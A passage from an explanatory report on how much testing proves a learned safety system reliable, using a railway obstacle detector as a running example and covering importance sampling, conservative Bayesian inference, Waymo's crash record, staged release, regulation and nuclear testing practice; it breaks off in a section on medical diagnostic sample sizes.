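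The railway can learn more from each real approach by comparing a measurement that every run produces, such as the distance at which the detector first reports the obstacle. Suppose its staff stage 299 random approaches, recreate each one in the simulator, and find that the simulated distance is never more than 90 metres too long. They can then say with 95% confidence that larger errors occur in at most 1 approach in 100, and require detection at 690 metres in the simulator instead of 600. One in 100 is still ten times the target. But a larger error causes a miss only if the simulated detection was already close to the limit, so the railway should also check how many detections fall just beyond 690 metres.

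### Testing rare dangers more often than they occur

Testers often want to include far more examples of a rare danger than the line would provide. They can correct for this by weighting the results, much as Wiesbrock does for cats and dogs. The method is called *importance sampling*:

w(x) = q(x) / t(x)

p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)

Here q(x) is the probability of case x in real use, t(x) is its probability in the test, and f(x) is 1 if the detector misses the case and 0 otherwise. The estimated miss rate p̂ is the weighted average over n tests.

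Suppose that 1 in 10,000 obstacles on the line is a person lying on the track, and that the testers raise this to 1 in 10. Each of these tests has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001, and every other test has a weight of 0.9999 / 0.9, or about 1.11. In 10,000 tests, the detector misses 20 of the 1,000 people lying down and 3 of the 9,000 other obstacles. Its estimated miss rate is

(20 × 0.001 + 3 × 1.11) / 10,000 ≈ 0.00034,

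or about 1 in 3,000, which is inside the target. Without the weights, the estimate would be 2.3 in 1,000.

Importance sampling saves the most work when failures are concentrated in the rare cases. If the detector missed 1 in 10 people lying on the track and no other obstacles, its overall miss rate would be 1 in 100,000. To estimate that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value, the testers would need about 10 million random obstacles, but only about 9,900 with the weighted test.

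The weighted average can also hide a serious problem. In the first example, the 20 missed people account for less than 1% of the estimated miss rate. A railway with a separate target for people should look at the unweighted result for them, which is 20 misses in 1,000.

The weights are also only as accurate as the frequencies used to calculate them. If national records list 3 people lying on the track among 30,000 obstacles, the true frequency could be anywhere from about 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 3,400, at 95% confidence. The correct weight could then be anywhere from about a fifth of 0.001 to almost three times 0.001.

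Testers who concentrate on one danger have fewer tests left for everything else. If 99% of the 10,000 tests show people lying down, only 100 show other obstacles, and each of those has a weight of about 100. A single miss then adds 1 in 100 to the estimate, ten times the limit. Even if the system misses none of the 100 obstacles, that result supports a limit of only about 3 in 100, however good the estimate may look.

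Sometimes the testers cannot calculate the weights. Zhao and colleagues note that an optimisation algorithm often picks the test cases within each kind of scenario. The testers then have to know, or approximate, how likely the algorithm was to pick each case. If they can't, they can use the misses in those cases to find faults but not to estimate a rate. Salako and Muhammad add that statistical methods of this kind usually need detailed failure data, complete prior assumptions or a validated simulation model.

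### Does scenario-based testing have a statistical foundation?

Car makers face the same problem on a larger scale. Demonstrating safety by driving at random could take millions or billions of miles, so they favour *scenario-based testing*. Testers define a situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and run many versions with different speeds and distances. Zhao and colleagues argue that the results, as testers currently produce them, do not support a claim about safety in use. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

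1. A safety claim needs a limit on the remaining risk, for example the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from real use.
2. Scenario testers usually choose cases because they are difficult, or because they fill gaps in a list.
3. Coverage of such a list does not translate into a failure probability, so it can't show how much risk remains or when to stop.
4. Most of the tests take place in simulators, and nobody has a rigorous method for converting a simulator's inaccuracy into a measurable effect on risk.

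They also question the common belief that scenario-based testing is better at finding the faults that matter. If a fault causes failures with probability q in real use, t random tests will miss it with probability (1 − q)ᵗ. If testers instead divide the t tests equally among n conditions, and the fault causes failures in only one of them, with probability d per test, the tests will miss it with probability (1 − d)ᵗᐟⁿ.

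The railway could run 1,200 tests, either at random or with 100 in each of its twelve combinations of weather and light. The following table shows what happens if a fault makes the detector miss 1 in 100 obstacles in a single condition.

| Condition with the fault | Share of obstacles | Chance that random tests overlook it | Chance that equal tests overlook it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather by day | 50% | 0.2% | 37% |
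| Snow at night | 0.02% | 99.8% | 37% |

Equal testing is much better at finding the snowy-night fault, but that fault causes only 2 misses per million obstacles. The daylight fault causes 5 misses per 1,000 obstacles, five times the railway's limit, and equal testing fails to find it more than a third of the time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better. They assume that a repair removes the whole fault and adds no new one, which is doubtful for a network that developers have to retrain.

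*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) takes a more favourable view. If vehicles record many kilometres of ordinary driving, analysts can measure how often each scenario occurs. For every scenario in the operational design domain, they multiply this frequency by the probability of a crash and the severity of its consequences. They add the results to estimate the total risk, and can calculate a confidence interval for the estimate.

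This reply is largely compatible with the position of Zhao and colleagues, who write the overall failure probability as the same kind of weighted sum and accept that scenario tests can support it. The disagreement is mostly about data. The calculation requires knowing how often each scenario occurs, including the rare ones, and the crash probabilities must be accurate for real roads even though most come from simulators.

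*WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a stopping rule for driving tests in which a learned model simulates the surroundings. Testers may stop when recent runs have added hardly any coverage or new kinds of failure, the uncertainty interval for the failure probability is narrow, there are few simulation errors, and the required categories have no unresolved gaps. The rule is a sensible way to decide that more of the same testing would reveal little. But a detector that consistently misses 1 obstacle in 20 could satisfy it, because the rule doesn't require the failure probability to be low. The railway would also have to require the upper end of the interval to be below its target.

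Zhao and colleagues seem right that passing a long list of scenarios does not establish a failure rate. They don't want to abandon such tests, however, and describe their own approach as complementary to existing methods.

### Which changes void earlier results

A test result applies to the configuration that the testers used. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to go through the deployment process again for every update of a learned component. How much of the earlier evidence the railway can keep depends on the change:

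| Change | What the railway can keep |
|---|---|
| The maker retrains the network | None of the passes. It can reuse the recordings if the developers have learned nothing from them. |
| The maker lowers the threshold | The result for misses, if the software reports everything above the threshold. It has to measure false alarms again. |
| The maker raises the threshold | The recordings, but it has to score them again because some detections may become misses. |
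| A new computer runs the same network | The result, if a replay of all the recordings gives the same outputs just as quickly. |
| The trains get a different camera or lens | Very little, because the recordings show what the old camera saw. |
| The trains need a longer distance to stop | The test runs, but it has to score them again with the new distance. |
| The trains move to another line or timetable | The results for conditions that the old test covered, with new weights. |

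Zhou points out that giving a product's language model new instructions, or new documents to consult, can alter the model's behaviour without any visible change to the product's code. A product that passed its tests may then need a new assessment.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) write that assessors tend to reuse all the old evidence or none of it when only the operating conditions change. They propose a compromise and illustrate it with a self-driving car that has a failure-free record in winter and now has to drive in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. For each season, the assessor starts out 80% confident that the car fails in no more than 1 scenario in 10,000.

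The method then calculates the lowest confidence in the car that is consistent with these beliefs and the test results. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the car fails in no more than 1 summer scenario in 1,000. Another 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the winter raise this to about 89.9%, only as much as about 120 summer scenarios would. Additional winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

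These percentages are degrees of belief that depend on the assessor's starting assumptions, so they don't meet the railway's requirement for a classical confidence level. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also assume that the car stays the same and leave software updates to future work, so the railway can't yet use their method to decide how much weight to give a test of the old detector after the maker retrains it.

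## Combining test results with other evidence and operating experience

Under the classical formula, a detector must detect 2,995 obstacles without a miss, regardless of who built it or how. The railway often has other evidence. The maker may have supplied earlier detectors that worked well, engineers may have checked the braking software line by line, and the train may carry a simple radar as a backup. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test results.

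A Bayesian assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible miss rate, and updates it with the test results. Unlike a classical confidence level, the result is a probability for the one detector under test, such as a 95% probability that it misses no more than 1 obstacle in 1,000.

No one has enough evidence to specify a complete prior, so assessors tend to pick a mathematically convenient distribution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that this adds unjustified assumptions, which heavily influence the result when a test produces few or no failures. They instead use *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

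### How many tests a prior belief saves

Suppose the assessor's only stated belief is that, with probability θ, the detector's miss probability is at most ε. The engineering goal ε is stricter than the limit p that the railway has to confirm. For the train, p is 1 in 1,000, and ε could be 1 in 10,000. Four steps then give the required number of tests.

1. A share θ of the probability lies between 0 and ε. The detectors in this range that are least likely to produce a clean record are those at ε, so the least favourable prior puts the whole share there.
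2. The remaining 1 − θ lies above ε. Anything between ε and p would still count in the detector's favour, so the least favourable prior puts this share just above p, where a detector breaks the limit but has the best chance of getting through the test.
3. A detector at ε detects n obstacles in a row with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and one at p does so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the confidence that the detector meets the limit after n clean tests is at least

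   θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

4. Setting this equal to the required confidence C and solving for n gives

   n ≥ ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − p)].

With C = 0.95, the train's detector needs these numbers of tests:

| Prior confidence θ that it misses at most 1 in 10,000 | Obstacles without a miss |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
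| 10% | 5,710 |

The result for 90% agrees with Zhao and colleagues, who report that fewer than 1,000 failure-free tests are enough for the same ε and p.

An assessor who starts out 50% confident that a detector is very good needs more tests than the classical 2,995 to reach 95% confidence, which means odds of 19 to 1. Starting at 90%, the odds are already 9 to 1, so the tests only have to roughly double them. Starting at 50%, the tests have to multiply the odds by 19. That would take 2,943 clean tests if a good detector never missed anything. But a detector at ε occasionally misses an obstacle, so each clean test is slightly weaker evidence that the detector is good, and the number needed rises above 2,995. The two methods need the same number of tests when the starting confidence θ is about 56%.

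The method can't support a limit stricter than ε, however many tests the detector passes, because the assessor's stated belief allows every good detector to have a miss rate of exactly ε. And a strong prior reduces the number of tests needed only if the detector misses nothing. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the detector is good, adds that no detector of this kind can do better than 1 miss in a million, and then sees one miss. The number of test obstacles required rises from 830 to about 7,660, compared with 4,742 for a classical test that permits one miss. It rises this much because the stated belief also allows all good detectors to be nearly perfect, in which case a miss is strong evidence that this detector isn't good.

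### Can anyone justify a strong prior for a trained model?

The choice of θ = 0.9 needs evidence to support it. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating what share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be as good as intended, and then reducing that share to allow for doubts about the data. This makes sense for simple reactor protection software, which engineers can analyse thoroughly and which has predecessors with long records. It is harder to justify for a trained detector, which has few predecessors and whose behaviour engineers cannot work out by inspecting its weights.

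The maker would need about 30,000 clean tests of one earlier version to find out whether that version missed at most 1 obstacle in 10,000. That is ten times as many tests as in the test that the prior was supposed to shorten. The maker could base θ on clean tests of the new detector instead, but it must not then count those tests again.

One reply is that the belief can be about the whole train rather than the network. Zhao and colleagues have in mind vehicles with a separate safety subsystem, simple enough for conventional verification, that brings the vehicle to a safe stop when the learned part fails. A radar with a fixed braking rule could do this for the train, at least for obstacles that the radar can detect. However, some safety subsystems use machine learning themselves. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the American driverless-taxi company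 Waymo, describes an independent, AI-based onboard layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Such a layer gives an assessor less reason for a strong prior than a conventional program would.

Assessors can also collect expert judgements systematically. Salako and Muhammad point to the American reactor risk study NUREG-1150, which formally interviewed experts to get probabilities for quantities nobody could measure. The interviewer may describe possible test results and ask the expert how surprising each would be. Others can then inspect the judgement, though it may still be wrong. If several values of θ remain defensible, Salako and Muhammad recommend showing how the conclusion changes with the value chosen.

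A Bayesian could add that the prior still matters even if the test leaves it out. Suppose nine in ten of the detectors that makers submit miss just over the limit of 1 obstacle in 1,000, and the rest miss 1 in 10,000. All take the classical test with 2,995 obstacles. About 5% of the bad detectors and 74% of the good ones pass. Because so many of the submitted detectors are bad, they make up 38% of those that pass. The test works as designed, but a railway that buys a detector that passed can be only about 62% confident, not 95%, that it meets the limit.

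The objection still seems right for a learned detector used alone. Hardly anyone could justify 90% confidence that the detector is ten times better than required, and below 56% confidence, conservative Bayesian inference requires more tests than the classical method. The Bayesian method seems most useful where a simple, well-understood backup provides much of the safety.

### When a clean record becomes suspicious

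The calculation so far assumes that one test's outcome does not affect the next. Salako and Zhao (2022) drop this assumption in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. Their model has two unknowns: x, the probability that any one test fails, and λ, the probability that a test fails given that the previous one failed. The tests are independent if λ equals x, and failures cluster if λ is larger. The assessor states how likely clustering is, and the method again finds the least favourable prior.

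That prior includes the extreme case λ = 1, in which the detector either fails every test in a campaign or passes every one. This could happen if, for example, the staff always tested just after cleaning the lens. If such a detector passes the first test, it will pass the next 10,000 too, so they provide no further evidence of its reliability.

If the train's assessor starts out 90% confident that the detector meets the goal of 1 miss in 10,000, and allows a 1% chance that the tests are correlated in this way, the number of clean tests needed for 95% confidence rises only from 830 to about 1,010. But confidence peaks at about 98% after some 4,500 clean tests, then declines, and falls below 95% again after about 15,600. A detector that misses 1 in 10,000 has only a 21% chance of getting that far without a miss, so correlation gradually becomes the better explanation for the clean results.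 If the assessor starts with a 5% chance of correlation, no number of clean tests is enough to reach 95% confidence.

Salako and Zhao find that some failures can give more confidence than none, because a few isolated failures show that the tests don't all pass or fail together. They also find that a clean record can't undermine confidence in a system that may be completely free of faults, such as a simple reactor protection program, but nobody expects a trained network to be fault-free.

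The railway could check its tests and scoring without waiting for misses by putting a deliberately weakened detector, known to miss about 1 obstacle in 100, through the same campaign. If that detector also gets through 1,000 obstacles without a recorded miss, the tests or the scoring are at fault.

### Records that only say "failure"

Conservative methods can still produce optimistic results if the data are incomplete. Salako and Muhammad compare two assessors, one who knows whether a safety monitor raised a false alarm or missed a danger, and one whose log records only that something failed.

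Both assessors need the same number of tests if there are no failures, but after one failure the numbers can differ enormously. If the assessors know only that the total failure probability cannot be zero, every acceptable monitor might raise false alarms but never miss a danger. In that worst case, an assessor who learns that the failure was a miss must conclude that the monitor isn't acceptable, and no number of later successes can restore confidence in it. The assessor with the coarse log doesn't know that the failure was a miss, and so calculates that a finite number of further successes is enough.

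The gap shrinks if evidence shows that neither kind of failure can be extremely rare. Salako and Muhammad still find a large gap in an example with a very strict target. After about 900 billion correct decisions and one failure, an assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions, a thousand times as many as an assessor using the coarse log would calculate.

At the railway's more modest target, logging the kind of error makes much less difference. Suppose the railway replays recordings with and without obstacles and allows 1 error of either kind in 1,000. The assessor is 90% confident that the detector makes at most 1 error in 10,000, and believes that each kind of error must occur at least once in a million recordings. After one error, the test needs about 6,970 recordings if the error is logged only as a "failure", and about 8,500 if it is logged as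 a "miss".

If a log doesn't record the type of each failure, the railway can repeat the calculation for every possible combination of types and use the lowest confidence. With two failures of unknown type, it would assume zero, one and then two misses. The lowest confidence can be zero, so the railway would do better to record the type of every failure from the start.

### Confidence in the whole argument

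Much of the evidence in an assurance case does not consist of successes and failures. For example, a reviewer may judge that the training pictures cover the line well or that the labels are reliable. Some researchers assign numbers to such judgements and combine them.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes each claim by three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief (belief that the claim is false) and uncertainty. Its example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In design tests the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives 0.956 for belief, 0.043 for disbelief and less than 0.001 for uncertainty. This uncertainty reflects only the sample size, so Herd and colleagues add more by hand to allow for pictures that may not be good enough.

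During operation, a *safety performance indicator* checks whether a claim still holds. Here it measures the share of nearby cones that the network misses in each frame, and counts a violation if that share is too high. Confidence in the claim rises slowly while no violations occur and drops immediately when one does. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues chose this rule because it reacts quickly, and they state that it is not Bayesian.

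The railway can use such a number to notice when its argument is getting weaker. For a train that meets few obstacles, a good indicator might be how often the radar reports something that the camera has not. But a confidence of 0.95 in "the pictures are representative" is partly a judgement, and it cannot be converted into a miss rate. The railway still needs the test on 2,995 obstacles, or a prior that it can defend.

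### Driving as a test

Once a system is in service, every hour of operation is also a test. Self-driving cars are the largest example. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure formula, a fleet would need

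ln 20 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show at 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars that drive day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. To show that the cars are 20% safer than people, they would need about 5 billion miles, according to Zhao and colleagues.

Prior evidence changes these figures as it does for the train. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles without a death, compared with 476 million at 10% confidence.

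Developers have often cited a measure that accumulates faster, the number of times a safety driver takes over from the car. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, used 51 months of Waymo's data to forecast takeovers, and consider the forecasts useful for planning tests. They warn against treating a fall in takeovers as proof of safety, because as the car improves, its driver may trust it too much and fail to take over when necessary.

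### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo's regularly updated *Safety Impact* page reports 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. This is almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but their result applies only if there are no deaths over that distance.

Several studies have compared the crash record with human driving. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an outside analysis, summarises the peer-reviewed comparisons by Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues. An insurance study appears in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The road-safety institute IIHS presents its own analysis in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

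| Comparison | Driverless miles | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 80% fewer injury crashes, 55% fewer crashes reported to police |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 92% fewer injury claims, 88% fewer property-damage claims |
| IIHS, 2026 | about 50 million | 81% fewer injury crashes, 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report |
| Waymo's running count, June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |

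Kusano and colleagues published a further comparison in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, the comparison found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. All these studies cover the same fleet, so they do not independently confirm one another, but they use different kinds of records and their results are in the same direction.

Human and driverless crash records need adjusting before they can be compared, because they don't count the same crashes. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report every crash in which somebody claims an injury. Waymo therefore raises the human figure to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, against 0.67 for its own cars. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. IIHS adjusted the driverless record instead,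 removing trivial events such as a car scraping its underside at the entrance to a car park. Its staff read the reports and kept the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported.

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, and that average human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Even the upper end of a 95% interval for Waymo's expected number of such crashes is only about 9, which is 85% fewer than 58.

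Even with no deaths, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short of showing, at 95% confidence, that its cars have a death rate no higher than that of human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, about three deaths would be expected over the same distance of human driving. One death would raise the upper limit on Waymo's rate to about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human figure. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries in its comparison and does not claim that there were no deaths. It is reasonable to expect fewer deaths from cars that cause so many fewer serious injuries, but this is inferred from the injury data, not from a measured death rate.

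The national figure is also a poor match because it covers motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison is with ordinary city streets, and because it counts deaths per mile, while a fleet's record counts its vehicles in fatal crashes. Waymo illustrates the second problem with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide. There is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has had one crash in 100 miles. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the number of crashes on all roads therefore makes the fleet look worse than it is.

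### New software and new cities

Waymo changed its software over the course of those miles. The company had reached 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so it added about 100 million in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a single version would need more than 16 months to cover 275 million. The record is therefore mainly evidence about how the company develops and releases software. Under Littlewood's rule of counting only the tests since the last change, most of those miles would not count.

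Zhao and colleagues propose something less drastic. The assessor states a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the method again assumes the worst prior that fits. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to reach 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. The new version then needs this many further miles:

| Confidence φ that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
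|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million a fresh start would take because it assumes less about the new version. The fresh start assumes 90% confidence that the new version itself is a hundred times safer than people. Here the assessor has that confidence only in the old version, and is 80% sure that the new one is no worse. An assessor who can directly justify 90% confidence in the new version should use that instead.

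The same calculation for the train shows how much evidence from the old version of a detector can count towards a retrained one. If the old version detected 830 obstacles without a miss and the assessor is 99% sure that retraining has done no harm, the new version must detect 242 more without a miss. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it must detect 2,190. Being 99% sure would need considerable justification for a neural network, because retraining that teaches it to detect branches may also make it miss deer.

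A move to a new city raises the same question about the conditions. Waymo's figures show no serious crashes in Atlanta, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers in the area would have about two such crashes over that distance, so there is a 15% chance of seeing none even if the cars are no safer. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more reportable crashes than for human drivers, from a small sample, while Waymo's later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two Austin results measure different things, but neither the Atlanta figure nor the IIHS figure would be a good basis for a decision about that city.

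Some conditions are missing from operating experience altogether. Waymo acknowledges that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so no number of miles driven in Phoenix can show how its cars would cope with a Chicago winter.

### Staged release

An operator that cannot prove a system safe before it enters service can at least start where a failure would do little harm and expand as the evidence grows. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

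In 2022, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini turned this idea into a statistical method that Salako and Muhammad describe as "confidence bootstrapping". The operator asks how likely the system is to get through the next stage without a failure, rather than seeking proof for its whole service life. Conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower limit on that probability. If the stage passes without a failure, the limit for the next one rises, and the operator can put more vehicles on the road.

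One stage could be a year of operation, in which the train meets 40 dangerous obstacles. Suppose the assessor is again 90% confident that the detector misses at most 1 in 10,000. Before any tests, the chance of at least one miss in the first year could be as high as 10%, because the remaining 10% of the probability might be that the detector misses everything. After 830 tests without a miss, that chance is at most 0.6%. The railway might accept this risk for one year at reduced speed, then repeat the calculation.

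Staged release suits a fleet that gathers experience quickly. With an attendant who catches nine in ten of the detector's misses, the railway could start service after 299 clean tests. But it would then need 67 years of ordinary service to encounter the other 2,696 obstacles required before it could remove the attendant. The railway therefore has to collect most of its evidence on the closed track, and the only use of staged release is to limit the damage if that evidence is wrong.

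The main weakness of staged deployment for cars is that developers usually change the software between stages. Each calculation then depends on a defensible belief that the new version is no worse than the previous one. The public also bears the risk of every stage, so the first stages have to be small enough that even an unsafe system would do little harm.

### What British and American regulators ask for

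Neither Britain nor the United States specifies how many test miles automated vehicles need. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The act does not express this level as a rate of deaths or injuries.

American federal law does not require proof that a driverless car meets any particular crash rate before it goes into service. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against technical standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, requires operators to report crashes, and can investigate and order corrections. A 2025 amendment brought the property-damage threshold for these reports closer to the rules for human drivers.

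IIHS criticises this system because operators don't have to report their mileage. In the reports from 2021 to 2024, IIHS counted 159 crashes serious enough for a person to report. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but the other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Those companies accounted for 70 of the crashes. IIHS president David Harkey said the data were not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

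The British standard is stricter than a comparison with average drivers, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, but it is also harder to check. Waymo compares its simulated collision avoidance with a model of an attentive, sober driver, but says it cannot compare crash rates this way because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. If careful drivers had half the average death rate, a fleet would need about 550 million miles without a death to show that it matched them.

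## How other disciplines decide that testing is sufficient

Regulators of driverless cars have not settled how much testing is enough, but people in other fields have had to decide this for decades. Nuclear engineers, medical researchers, biometrics testers and military testers differ in what they count, how many tests they need, who judges the reasons behind a test, and what happens after a failure.

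### Nuclear engineering: thousands of simulated emergencies

A reactor protection system monitors conditions such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down when they become dangerous. It rarely has to act, so nuclear engineers count demands, as railway engineers do, and each demand in a test is a whole simulated emergency.

The largest British example is the test of about 46,000 demands that Littlewood reports for Sizewell B. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe the plan, for which Rolls-Royce and Associates built a test harness that fed simulated plant signals to a representative set of the protection equipment. Each test took about five minutes, so 46,000 would take one harness about 160 days of continuous testing. If the system handles that many random demands without a failure, the zero-failure formula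 gives 99% confidence that its probability of failure per demand is at most 1 in 10,000.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the same target for the assessment of Sizewell B. The plant's safety analysis required a failure probability of only 1 in 1,000 from the software, and a separate hard-wired system could also shut the reactor down. The assessors wanted a margin, and British practice treated 1 in 10,000 as about the best that could be claimed for software. The designers therefore had to build a plant that did not need software to be more reliable than testers could check.

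Most claims in the nuclear industry are more modest. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes tests at EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations. One set covered two devices in a chain. The first detects when a strain reading changes by more than 60 units in 7 seconds, and the second raises the alarm. EDF wanted to claim that the chain fails on no more than 1 demand in 100. It had no facility for running many tests on the whole chain, so it tested the devices separately, with about 3,000 tests on the alarm device and more than 3,000 on the detector.

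If each device passes 3,000 random tests, each has a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. The chain fails if either device fails, so its failure probability is at most the sum, 2 in 1,000, with at least 90% confidence. This bound holds even if the devices' failures are related, whereas multiplying the miss probabilities of the train's camera and radar requires their misses to be independent. However, EDF's method assumes that the simulated signals sent to the alarm device resemble those the detector would send.

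The detector initially failed some tests, in which the strain rose only slightly faster than the alarm limit. The cause was an undocumented feature that rounded the time setting down to a multiple of 5 seconds, so 7 seconds would become 5. EDF changed the configuration and ran a new set of tests, all of which the detector passed. Salako and Zhao describe the same practice for reactor protection systems, where engineers fix the fault and resume testing with a new sequence of demands.

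EDF treated the alarm device differently. The device took longer than expected to respond and to restart after a power cut, and its output flashed when an input changed. The engineers discussed this with the manufacturer, accepted the behaviour and added it to the operating instructions. That may have been the right decision, but it shows how much a test result depends on the definition of a failure. The maker of the train's detector shouldn't be able to decide after a test that reporting an obstacle at 590 metres instead of 600 is close enough.

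Such tests are affordable. Another EDF test, on relays that protect motors, cost about £50,000 to £70,000 and supported a claim of 1 in 100. The engineers needed three to six months to specify the tests and about six more to run and analyse them.

### Where nuclear test cases come from, and who judges them

Nuclear engineers can take their test cases from the plant's risk analysis, which lists possible accidents and how often they are expected to occur. In *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) did this for the control system of an experimental loop in an American test reactor. They simulated the pressure, temperature and flow during selected accidents and fed the results to the control system. Thirteen further models varied details such as the timing and the way components failed.

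The railway could copy this procedure with Wiesbrock's operational profile, but this would be harder. Physics largely determines how pressure falls after a pipe breaks, and a simulator can calculate when the system should respond. The railway's tests would have to cover things like the appearance of a shopping trolley at dusk, which no equation can predict.

A British nuclear operator has to persuade the regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), that a system is good enough, and test results alone are not sufficient. The main principle in *Computer Based Safety Systems*, ONR's guide for inspectors, requires two kinds of evidence. "Production excellence" means that the developers followed suitable standards throughout development. "Confidence-building measures" are checks on the resulting system, which can include statistical tests. According to a document ONR published during its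 assessment of the UK EPR reactor design, these checks should use the final version of the software. According to a research review on ONR's site, no single method is sufficient to estimate software reliability accurately.

A trained network could satisfy the second requirement far more easily than the first. The railway can count the detector's misses the way EDF counted missed alarms, but it can't inspect a network's design as it would a program's.

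### What a study for the British regulator concluded about AI

ONR commissioned a study of machine learning in nuclear plants from the safety consultancy Adelard. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) concludes that testing cannot feasibly demonstrate the reliability that safety systems typically require. Its argument has four main steps:

1. Learned components usually have vast input spaces, and tests can cover only a tiny part of them.
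2. With ordinary software, testers deal with this by testing boundary values, such as speeds just above and below a limit. A learned component may have no boundaries that testers can identify.
3. Even if testers find the boundaries, they can't assume that the component behaves predictably between them. Learned models have failed far from any expected edge case.
4. In most applications, a person has to supply or check the correct answer for every test, which is impractical on a large scale.

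The second and third steps are strong reasons not to rely on a few carefully chosen cases. They matter less for random tests, which don't require predictable behaviour between test cases. The first step is no obstacle to random testing, because the number of random tests needed doesn't depend on how many inputs are possible.

The remaining difficulty is checking the answers, and how much work that takes depends on the target. People can check 2,995 approaches to an obstacle and could probably check 30,000, but not 3 billion. Adelard's conclusion therefore seems right for strict targets but too broad for targets of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, which are common in the nuclear industry. At those levels, it is harder to find inputs that represent real use than to check the answers.

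Adelard also warns against relying on a model's own confidence values, since there is little evidence that they match the probability of a correct answer. The railway should therefore not treat a value of 0.99 as a 1% chance of error. It can still use a confidence value as a threshold, because its tests measure how often the detector misses obstacles at that threshold.

Adelard expects developers to validate the model again completely after any change to the training process. It considers systems that keep learning in service unlikely to be justifiable. For other learned components, it recommends designing the plant to tolerate their errors, or to detect them and recover. One way is to restrict the component's output to a range that is safe even if the component is wrong. This works for a program that fine-tunes a pump within fixed limits, but it isn't enough on its own for an obstacle detector,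 because "no obstacle" is a normal output that is dangerous when wrong.

### Medicine: how many patients a diagnostic test needs

Medical researchers measure a diagnostic test's misses and false alarms separately. Misses lower its *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom it detects, and false alarms lower its *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom it clears.

Researchers often choose the sample size from the precision they want. If they expect a sensitivity of Se and want to know it to within d at 95% confidence, the number of people with the disease is

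n = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / d².

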